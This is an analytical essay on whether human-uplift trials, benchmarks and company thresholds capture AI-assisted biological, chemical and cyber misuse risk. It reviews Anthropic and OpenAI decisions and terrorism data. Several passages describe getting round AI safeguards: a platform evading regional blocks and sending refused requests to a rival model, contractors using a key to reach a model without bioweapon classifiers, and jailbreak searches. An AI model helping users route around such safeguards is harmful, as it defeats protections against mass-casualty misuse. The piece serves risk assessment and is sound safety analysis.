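If 10,000 novices made a serious attempt, a 1% success rate would mean 100 successes. A trial with zero successes out of 75 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of up to 3.9%, or 390 successes among those 10,000. A developer could report the trial accurately and still be badly wrong if it concluded that no novices would succeed.

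One success wouldn't show that the model helped either, since that person might have succeeded without it. Some participants in both groups of the Active Site trial succeeded, but too few for the trial to detect moderate uplift reliably. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

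### Should human uplift be the core measure?

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that developers should make human uplift a core measure of safety and report it as routinely as benchmark scores. A model does this kind of harm through a person, they reason, so testing the model alone leaves out half of the system. Benchmarks don't involve a user, and red-teamers often stop once the model produces harmful content, without checking whether anyone could act on it or could have found it through a search engine.

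The results so far support much of this argument. A developer that looked only at virology benchmarks would have expected the Active Site novices to achieve far more than they did, and looking only at refusals would not have shown how much more novices could do on Zhang and colleagues' tasks.

The proposal also includes stricter statistics. Vaccaro and colleagues think missing a real danger is a worse mistake here than reporting an effect that isn't real, which is the main concern in most social science. A trial should therefore have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety. If it finds no significant difference, the researchers should not take that as evidence that the model is safe. They should run an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out an effect above a limit set in advance.

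If the limit is a fivefold uplift, the example Vaccaro and colleagues give, the Active Site trial is quite reassuring about average novices using mid-2025 models, because its data fit poorly with any uplift above 2.6 times. If the limit is twofold, the trial is inconclusive. The choice of limit therefore needs a justification, and forecasters have tried to supply part of one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. If they are right, a fivefold limit would not be reached until the risk had already roughly doubled.

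Trials need more participants to meet this standard when few people succeed without AI. If 6.6% succeed without it, as in the Active Site trial, about 53 people per group give a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase. If only 1% succeed without it, the trial needs about 470 per group, and at 0.1% it needs roughly 4,900. These figures are standard approximations for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The tasks that would worry a government most are likely to have success rates near the low end of this range.

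Time is another obstacle. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, comparable to that of building a leading biology benchmark, but the trial took four people more than a year. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each model. This would work only where a company can still tighten safeguards after a bad result, which rules out open-weight models.

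Vaccaro and colleagues similarly propose using past trials to fit a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. They would run new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift passes a set level. There are probably too few comparable trials to fit such a regression well yet. Active Site also showed that a model can score high on benchmarks but provide little uplift in the laboratory, so a regression based on written tasks could be badly wrong about physical ones.

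Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so every trial depends on a safer substitute task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks. They suggest in one place that a substitute should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on those tasks, but an appendix accepts a correlation of 0.25, which explains about 6%. A substitute that barely met the weaker standard would be little help in deciding whether to release a model.

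A trial of average novices can also miss the determined attackers whom Vaccaro and colleagues say safety research should focus on. They recommend varying participants' training, scaffolds, computing power and practice, and testing fine-tuned models where possible, so a trial using their design could recruit the most able novices, train them for a month and give them an expert's jailbreak. But its result could differ greatly from that of a trial with untrained volunteers and a chat window, and both results would be called uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the label doesn't specify the study's design or the quantity it estimates. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a threshold based on an uplift ratio, and regulators would have to settle the design and the quantity before adopting it.

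## What have developers decided when the two kinds of evidence differed?

Developers have mostly had to decide without good trials. At release they have ability tests, sometimes a small study of people using the model, and a threshold that depends on a word like "significant". When the test results have been worrying and the evidence from user studies has been weak or missing, Anthropic and OpenAI have usually treated their lower thresholds as crossed, but they have been slower to do so with their upper thresholds.

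### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not established that the model had crossed the company's lower weapons threshold. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company calling this "a precautionary and provisional action". Anthropic's models had kept improving in their knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the company could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

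The evidence from trials with people was mixed. Opus 4 had helped participants in Anthropic's planning trial write better weapons plans, but the company's small laboratory pilot had found no uplift. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to show that a model was safely below a threshold, so a gap in the evidence counted in favour of safeguards.

The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 came out at the same time without ASL-3. Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) still describes Sonnet 4 as noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry, and the company kept it under lighter safeguards, mainly harmlessness training and a way to report vulnerabilities. The planning trial's ratios were about 2.5 for Opus 4 and 1.7 for Sonnet 4, so both models would have stayed under the lighter safeguards if Anthropic had used only the fivefold threshold that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example.

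ASL-3 adds classifiers that block dangerous answers as the model writes them. Anthropic exempts some users from these classifiers after manually checking that their organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and has good information security. It also pays people who report universal jailbreaks and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of them.

### OpenAI and biology

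A month before the Opus 4 release, OpenAI had a similar doubt about o3 and o4-mini and left both models below its High threshold. Its system card for the two models lists four biology tests, all of them questions put directly to the models with no human user involved.

The results were close to the threshold. Versions without refusals could piece together information on all five stages of making and releasing a biological weapon. Both models beat the average human score on troubleshooting virology experiments, but so did the much older GPT-4o, which suggests the test had become too easy to be informative. On questions about hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print, the two newer models scored above the 80th percentile of PhD-level experts but below the experts' consensus answers. Only a version of o3 with web browsing and no refusals beat the median expert at fixing faulty laboratory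 protocols.

OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and expected them to cross that line soon. It also described its test results as a lower bound, so scores just under the line are weak evidence that a model belongs below it. Some scores could also have been too high, since a model that can browse may look up the answers. Anthropic's rule would probably have required stronger safeguards for the same model.

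OpenAI also found that o3 and o4-mini could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It considered this risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. Neither of its thresholds covered that case, since High concerns novices and known threats, while Critical concerns experts and new ones. A model could therefore become much more useful to a trained team that wants to make a known pathogen and still not cross either threshold. OpenAI treated the finding as an early sign of what novices might soon be able to do.

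Later studies, whose results OpenAI did not have in April, partly support leaving o3's risk classification unchanged. Novices with AI models, including o3, did far better on written biology tasks than novices without them, but the large laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 found no clear benefit on its main outcome.

OpenAI soon changed its approach. In June 2025 it announced preparations for models that would reach High in biology, and by August it was treating ChatGPT Agent as High. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, the company treats all three models in the family as High in biology, including Luna, the cheapest. The results of the laboratory trial, which tested much weaker models, came out between these two decisions and did not lead the company to return to its earlier approach.

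### OpenAI and cybersecurity

The o3 decision was easier in cybersecurity. Given twelve attempts at each task, o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking challenges. But in a simulated network modelled on a small online shop, it didn't come close to finishing unless OpenAI's testers gave it part of the solution code. Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, tested o3 separately and thought it would be of only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. The firm based this view on how the model performed alone, without a human user.

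By July 2026 OpenAI was treating the GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity too. The two stronger ones, Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits, but in tests they could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by themselves, so OpenAI placed them below Critical.

OpenAI reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. The company chose to start conservatively and adjust as it learned from real use, and it admits that this creates friction for harmless users. The High threshold explains why Sol has safeguards, but GPT-5.5 already had the same rating, so the threshold doesn't explain why Sol's safeguards are so much stricter.

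OpenAI also estimated how often Sol would break its rules in ordinary use. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who had allowed this, and had Sol write a new final reply to each. An automated grader checked the replies for violations. The company forecast, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. To check the method, it simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with GPT-5.5's actual behavior. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer kinds of violation.

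Random sampling of conversations works well for harassment, which is common enough to count, but it would be almost useless for weapons. If one conversation in a hundred million came from someone seriously trying to make a biological weapon, a random sample of a million would have about a 1% chance of including such a conversation. For rare misuse, OpenAI instead looked for the worst case, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks.

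### Astra

On 7 August 2026, less than a month after the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in its then-unreleased model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests over the previous few days and the views of experts.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

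- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

Under this definition, the model does the work itself, without a novice or expert, so a trial showing that it gives people little help would not count against a Critical rating. No such trial existed for Astra, because the public had never used it.

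OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its reasoning for risky actions, including during training. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. Its framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, but OpenAI began applying them when it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level.

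This was a stricter reading than OpenAI had given o3, which it also thought might be close to a threshold. OpenAI compares the Astra decision to its preparations in biology in June 2025, but those were mainly for models still approaching the threshold. With Astra, it restricted work on a model it already had.

### Anthropic's two Risk Reports

Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports in 2026, after it rewrote its policy. In them it rates the risk that remains with safeguards in place. In February it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons higher, at "low" with substantial uncertainty, although it judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, could not yet give well-resourced groups any uplift with such weapons.

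Differences in safeguards and possible damage explain that order. Opus 4.6 could produce a lot of information about known weapons, but classifiers were supposed to block it. For novel weapons, Anthropic listed only continued monitoring of the model's abilities, and the possible damage was far larger.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 covers stronger models, including Claude Mythos 5. In that model's system card, Anthropic treats it as having CB-1 abilities (the company's lower weapons threshold) but judges that it does not cross CB-2 (the upper one). Mowshowitz notes that the August report cites a study of 2025 models with an uplift of 1.42, which matches the pooled estimate from the large laboratory trial. A figure like that does not worry him. He cares much more about a tenfold gain, or about people becoming able to do something they could not do at all. Anthropic kept its safeguards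 regardless.

Anthropic's risk estimate for novel weapons is based on relevant groups rather than ordinary users. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic estimated a 1–10% chance that each group would try to develop such a weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5–20% chance per decade that a finished weapon would be used or escape. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. He reports overall estimates of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what about ten such groups would give.

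Mowshowitz objects that the steps are connected. A group is more likely to try if it expects to succeed, and a good enough model makes success more likely. If a model doubled the chance of success, and that doubled the number of attempts, the risk would be four times as high. He also thinks the 5–20% figure is far too low, given how often dangerous material has escaped by accident.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also writes in the August report that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the threshold for novel weapons. The wording that Anthropic replaced in May would have required it to explain why "significant uplift" did not count as significant help, although that wording also set a higher threshold for damage.

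### The contractors

The August report also describes an accident at Anthropic that is the best natural experiment so far on what happens when many ordinary people use a dangerous model without its main safeguard. When Anthropic first deployed models with the new biological classifiers in May 2025, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, and nobody noticed until April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models during those eleven months.

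The cause was a label meant for internal traffic. It turned off both blocking and logging, so nothing reached the staff who review suspicious conversations. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that many of these vendors could not have screened out even unsophisticated attackers, the group its lower threshold is about. It thinks such an attacker could probably have been hired, for example as a red-teamer.

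In its February report, the company listed manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers as one of its protections. At the time, tens of thousands of people were in effect exempt without having been vetted.

After Anthropic found the gap, it had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had written and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming contractors, whose job was to try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

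Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But it changed its rating of the weapons risk in February from very low to low. (It also raised its rating for misaligned models from very low to low, but for unrelated reasons.)

These two conclusions are consistent because the review examined what the contractors did, while the February rating concerned what could have happened. The rating was based on the assumption that classifiers covered traffic they did not cover, and that assumption was false even though nobody seems to have exploited the gap. Anthropic also thought that finding one such gap made other undiscovered gaps more likely.

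In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use its models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out.

### What a clean record shows

A sample of 50,000 people is large enough to estimate what typical users do, but far too small to reliably find someone who wants to kill thousands of people. Suppose one person in a million would seriously use a model to build a biological weapon. A random group of 50,000 would have about a 5% chance of including even one such person. So even if the unguarded model would have greatly helped that person, the review would have found nothing at least 95% of the time.

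The formula for the evidence in a failed red-team attempt applies here too. If the episode had a 5% chance of exposing a dangerous model and no chance of producing a false alarm, a clean result provides about 0.07 bits of evidence and lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by about 5%. A few days' work by a competent red team would be much more informative.

The record puts an upper limit on how common serious misuse is. If the contractors were a random sample of the public and the review missed nothing, the true rate would probably be below 1 in 16,000. Among ten million users, that could still mean around 600 people.

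Neither condition holds very well. Contractors were paid to do something else, usually in short conversations. An attacker could also have hidden among the red-teamers, whose flagged transcripts were the most likely to contain a real attempt that looked like work. If staff drew their 30 transcripts from the 378 flagged ones, they had an 8% chance of picking any particular one. A careful expert might not have been flagged at all, since a specialist's questions about one difficult step can look like ordinary research.

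Mowshowitz argues that few people want to carry out attacks and that doing so is hard. He therefore expects no attacks until well after models have made them possible for some of the people who want to. If he is right, typical use will look safe both before and after models cross the threshold.

Evidence from use can also be weak when nobody is trying to hide anything. In the February report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, based partly on a survey of how its model was used. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* calls the survey little evidence about the level of risk, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

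### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Companies rarely announce that a model has crossed a threshold. More often, they treat the threshold as crossed or report that they cannot rule out that it has been, and their wording shows how they handled the remaining uncertainty.

| Model | Threshold | Company's finding | Treated as crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | High, biology | "On the cusp" | No |
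| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Anthropic's lower weapons threshold | Cannot rule it out | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | High, biology and cybersecurity | "Treating" the models as High | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Critical, cybersecurity | Not reached | No |
| Astra (August 2026) | Critical, cybersecurity | Cannot rule it out | Yes, during development |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Anthropic's upper weapons threshold | Falls short, "with some uncertainty" | No |

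Since o3, developers have added safeguards when they were unsure whether a model had crossed a lower threshold. Anthropic's wording about the lower threshold has become firmer. It could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed it, treated Mythos 5 as over it, and judged in the Mythos 5.1 system card that the model had the capability the threshold describes. If Anthropic had waited for that judgement before adding classifiers, its models would have gone without them for another sixteen months.

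At the upper thresholds, Astra is the only model for which doubt was enough to trigger stronger safeguards. Cost may be one reason. Once a company has built classifiers for one model, adding them to the next is fairly cheap, whereas protection against well-funded teams is expensive and may delay a release. But the evidence for the other models may also have been weaker. GPT-5.6 failed to carry out complete attacks in testing, and OpenAI accepted real costs with Astra when the results changed.

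The upper weapons threshold is harder to judge from outside. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post, the reviewers agree that the model probably does not cross it, but object that the decision depends too heavily on the opinions of a few experts. They also suspect that poor elicitation may have lowered one of the automated scores. They are most concerned that Anthropic did not ask any third party to assess the model's chemical and biological abilities before making the decision.

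Mowshowitz is harsher about the evidence for Mythos 5. He thinks it showed a good deal of uplift, which Anthropic partly explained away by pointing to the model's poor strategic judgement. He argues that a team stuck on one technical problem doesn't need strategic advice and might get what it needs from a single conversation. He also observes that Anthropic took the danger seriously enough to put very strict classifiers on anything biological.

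So the safeguards may be adequate even if the rating is wrong. Mowshowitz thinks both companies' decisions about what to release and when look good so far. But he argues that they should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing "should not count", and should need much stronger reasons to loosen one while a decision is pending. Of the decisions in the table, the decision on Opus 4 is the clearest case of a company following a rule it had written in advance for uncertain results, though Anthropic has since removed that rule.

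Anthropic can fairly reply that it discloses more than it has to. Outsiders know about the contractors only because Anthropic published the episode, partly so that other developers would check for the same gap. The Next Web found nothing comparable from any rival. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, can also order an external review of the Risk Reports, but had not done so by August.

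## Should a few skilled attackers set the threshold for everyone?

An AI model could be very dangerous even if it helps only the few people capable of a catastrophic attack. The case for basing thresholds on those people depends on two claims: that a small number of attacks do much of the harm, and that unusually capable attackers carry them out. Records of terrorism support the first claim much better than the second.

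### A few attacks cause many of the deaths

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analysed terrorist attacks worldwide since 1968. The 9,101 fatal attacks killed an average of 4.35 people each, but the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749, about 7% of all the deaths in the data.

Deaths per attack follow a heavy-tailed distribution, so enormous attacks are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict. Among attacks with at least 12 deaths, the frequency of an attack that kills *x* people is roughly proportional to *x*^−2.38. On that curve, attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are about 24 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 100. Even so, attacks that kill 1,000 to 10,000 people would cause about 40% as many deaths in total as attacks that kill 100 to 1,000.

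Casualties may be even more unevenly distributed across chemical and biological attacks. Clauset and colleagues estimate an exponent of 1.5 for deaths and injuries combined in these attacks. With any exponent below 2, attacks in each tenfold larger size range cause more casualties in total than those in the range below, so any estimate of harm depends mostly on the worst possible attack. But the data include only 19 chemical and biological attacks. The nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway accounts for 96% of the casualties, and the researchers say its recorded figure is too high.

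The data give less support to the idea that the largest attacks need unusually capable attackers. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) estimate an 11–35% chance of at least one attack as large as 9/11 between 1968 and 2007, so an attack of that size was not a statistical outlier. They also report the same pattern whatever the weapon, and whatever the size, age and experience of the organisation. If only an elite could carry out the largest attacks, we might expect those attacks to depart from the pattern of the rest, but they lie on the same curve. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because different causes can produce a single curve, and Clauset and colleagues accept that large attacks may differ from small ones in how they are carried out.

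Individual cases also show that a more skilled attacker can kill fewer people. Peter Bergen, writing in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), compares Bruce Ivins with Omar Mateen. Ivins was one of the leading biological weapons researchers in the United States, and the FBI concluded that he alone sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Mateen had no training from any terrorist group and killed 49 people with guns in an Orlando nightclub in 2016. But Ivins sent his anthrax by post, so the five deaths may not show how many people someone with his skills could have killed.

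### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had intent, money and scientists. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive non-state programme uncovered so far. The programme's head, Seiichi Endo, had done PhD studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

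The programme apparently harmed nobody. The cult tried to make botulinum toxin and produced an estimated 450 metric tons of liquid, which members sprayed from trucks near the Japanese parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. One member nearly drowned in a tank of the liquid and showed no signs of illness. The cult then tried anthrax but had only a vaccine strain.

Its chemical weapons did work. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that the cult's sarin attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whose team interviewed former members, explained that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Endo knew about viruses but had little experience with bacteria.

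Bleek argues that the biological programme would have failed for several independent reasons. Even if the cult had obtained a dangerous strain, it would probably have struggled to grow it, and even if it had succeeded, its crude sprayers would have made few people ill. An attack of this kind succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose an attack has five steps and a beginner has a 20% chance of completing each one (these numbers are invented). The beginner's overall chance of success is about 0.03%, and a model that raises the chance at one step to 80% raises the total to only 0.13%. A trained person who has a 90% chance at four of the steps and a 20% chance at the fifth starts at 13%, and the same help on the fifth step raises the total to 52%.

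Endo was more like the trained person than the beginner, although Aum was weak at more than one step. A trial with novices would not include anyone like him, while a red team of experts would probably include the bacteriologist he lacked. Testing only beginners and complete expert teams could therefore miss the people a model would help most.

It is hard to tell how much a model would have helped Aum. According to CNAS, the cult's leaders often exaggerated their progress to please its founder, and good technical advice might not have stopped them. But they kept returning to the project after failures, and a model might have pointed out some of their mistakes. Bleek thinks bungling caused the failures as much as the difficulty of the task did, and that a later group may be less inept.

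### The skilled users Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides better evidence about skilled users today. It describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

In one case, a platform evaded Anthropic's regional blocks and served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. One request concerned a grant application for work at a military research institute to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at escaping immunity. Anthropic's classifier blocked the exchanges, and the platform's developer built a way to send refused requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer returned within days.

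In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models, which the company thinks gave mostly clerical help. But in about an hour, a customer of another reseller used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application on viruses related to smallpox. The classifier did not block it, partly because the research was explicitly about weakening a virus. The last two cases involved research on venoms and toxins.

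These cases show that capable scientists, some at state-linked institutions, want to use American models badly enough to evade controls, but not that any of them would attack anyone. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. We can't count attempted attacks from this evidence, and a company can report only the cases it notices.

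The classifier did little to stop the toxin researchers. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A safeguard with a threshold set for novices can therefore leave skilled users almost unaffected. Anthropic also says that openly malicious requests often suggest an unsophisticated user, since skilled users can make their work look legitimate. An estimate based on openly malicious requests would therefore understate attackers' skill.

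### Adding up the attackers

To find which group matters most, one can multiply the number of people or teams in each group who attempt an attack each year by how much a model raises their chance of success. The figures in this example are invented.

| Group | Attempts per year | Rise in chance of success | Added successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 | 0.0001 (0.01 percentage points) | 0.001 |
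| Trained individuals | 0.1 | 0.02 (2 points) | 0.002 |
| Expert teams | 0.05 | 0.01 (1 point) | 0.0005 |

The model adds 0.0035 successes a year, or about one every 286 years. Trained individuals account for 57% of these, although as a group they make only one attempt per decade. The average rise in the chance of success per attempt is only about 0.03 percentage points, because novices make almost 99% of the attempts. Even an accurate estimate of this average would therefore provide very little information about which attackers account for the added risk.

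But the result is very sensitive to the assumptions. The next table shows each group's share of the added harm if the model helps novices ten times as much, or if an expert team's attack does 100 times as much damage as anyone else's.

| Assumption (all invented) | Novices | Trained individuals | Expert teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 29% | 57% | 14% |
| Novices' rise is ten times larger | 80% | 16% | 4% |
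| An expert team's attack does 100 times the damage | 2% | 4% | 94% |

An average can hide most of the danger, as the tail-risk argument holds, but it doesn't follow that the most skilled attackers should set the threshold. That depends on how many people in each group would try, how much the model helps them and how much damage they could do. If expert teams could start a pandemic and others could cause only a local outbreak, the results for expert teams are the most relevant. If both would use the same known pathogen, there is little reason to give an expert's success more weight than a novice's.

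Company thresholds can easily miss the middle group. OpenAI's o3 decision exposed a gap between its two thresholds, and a trained scientist who needs help with a known weapon falls into it. Anthropic's upper threshold concerns well-resourced teams, so it doesn't cover a scientist working alone.

### Do experts need the help?

The tail-risk argument has less force for attackers who already have every skill they need, because they have less to gain from a model. If a team would succeed 90% of the time without a model, the model can add at most ten percentage points. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it judged that o3's help to experts with known threats posed limited risk. This reasoning is much weaker for people like Endo, whose expertise was in the wrong subject, or for a team that lacks one specialist.

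A threshold can also focus on one of two kinds of danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes OpenAI's distinction, from a 2024 study, between increasing access, where a model gives more people the information and expertise to use known biological threats, and increasing novelty, where it helps people develop new ones. Anthropic justified the safeguards for its novice threshold mainly by the risk of wider access.

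Wider access could also lead to more attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that AI may change how many actors can carry out an attack, how often they try, and how likely they are to succeed. Suppose the novices in the first table had no chance without the model, and its release raises their attempts from 10 to 50 a year. They would then add 0.005 successes a year instead of 0.001, and would account for two-thirds of the new total. A trial that measures only success rates would not detect the extra attempts.

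### How often do intent and skill coincide?

Few people want to commit mass murder, and few know how to make a biological weapon. Suppose one adult in a million has the intent, one in 10,000 has the skill, and the two are unrelated. Among six billion adults, the expected number with both would be 0.6. If that were roughly right, a threshold based on skilled individuals would concern almost nobody.

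But intent and skill may not be independent. Bergen describes a study of 79 jihadist terrorists involved in five major attacks. More than half had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. In a study of 335 terrorists with various ideologies, engineering was by far the most popular subject among those who went to university. An engineering degree doesn't teach anyone to grow a virus, but it may make learning to do so easier. Groups can also recruit people with the skills they lack, as Aum did.

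The argument that few people have both the intent to attack and the skill to do so is a better reason to ignore today's experts than to ignore novices. If many more people have the intent than the skill, lack of skill protects everyone else, and a model that provides the skill removes that protection.

Another reason for doubt is that terrorists usually choose simpler methods. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that they have historically favoured technologies that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, a description that fits guns and vehicles but not pathogens. This should lower estimates of how many people in any group would attempt a biological attack. Terrorists may still use AI, however. Bergen cites a July 2026 study in which a researcher interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group,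 and found that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives.

Attackers also need materials, equipment and somewhere to work, which a chatbot can't supply. In August 2026, Stanford scientists announced that an AI system had designed 16 new viruses, none of which causes disease in people. Bergen notes that such work remains highly complex and requires special laboratories. Progress in design therefore helps people who already have a laboratory much more than those who don't, so it adds more to what the most capable attackers can do than to the number of people who can attack.

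### Can a model replace laboratory skill?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye that a culture is going wrong. If making a biological weapon depends on it, reading a chatbot's instructions will not be enough. Danzig's and Bleek's accounts of Aum both support this view.

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. From this case and past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses, they identify the elements of success that a language model can describe in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic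 DNA. They report that all three gave accurate instructions, and conclude that such models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

The bomb is weak evidence about biology, because Danzig thinks a recipe is enough in chemistry but not in biology. The bomber, Anders Behring Breivik, also advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, but Bleek says no evidence has emerged that he obtained anthrax bacteria. The poliovirus conversations are more relevant, but they show only that the models could give good instructions, because nobody followed those instructions in a laboratory. When Active Site tested novices on related laboratory tasks, those with newer models completed the full set of core tasks no more often than those with only the internet.

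But the models' bad advice explains part of that trial's result, so the trial doesn't prove the argument about tacit knowledge. Better models can correct the advice without anyone gaining hands-on skill.

Models also have much of what people call tacit knowledge. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model tested beat most PhD-level experts on multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge, as o3 had done earlier. But such a test can cover only knowledge that someone has written down, so a model could answer every question correctly and still be unable to teach a beginner steady technique.

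Brent and McKelvey are therefore probably right that the barrier is lower than many assessments assume, but they have not shown that it is gone. How much of it remains matters a great deal for thresholds. If words can replace most laboratory experience, a new model might raise novices' chances by ten times as much as in the original calculation, and novices would account for most of the added risk. If practice remains essential, people who already have laboratory training will gain the most.

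### Replacing one actor with a total

Risk thresholds limit harm whoever causes it, so unlike capability thresholds, they don't have to specify an actor. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a limit on how much an AI system may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Nuclear regulators already use such limits. In Britain, a plant's risk is unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying, and "broadly acceptable" if that chance is below 1 in a million.

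Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a formula for the harm that AI adds through misuse:

ΔE[*H*] = Σ (*N*₁*P*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*P*₀*h*₀)

*N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the harm from a success. The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. The sum covers every route to harm, so it puts novices and experts on one scale, as Google DeepMind's expected-harm threshold does. The first table shows a simple case in which AI changes only *P* and every success does the same harm.

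A total also shows where safeguards would help most. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 0.002 successes a year. With the original invented figures, the model adds 0.0035. The developer could get under the limit by blocking all the help to trained individuals, which leaves 0.0015, but not by blocking all the help to novices, which leaves 0.0025.

The formula can account for how a company releases its model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by 1 if the public can use the model through the company's own service, by less than 1 if access is restricted, and potentially by more than 1 if anyone can download the weights. A more detailed version allows a separate multiplier for each route to harm. Separate multipliers are useful because vetting might exclude most novices but would not necessarily have excluded Ivins, who had a government job and access to highly secure laboratories.

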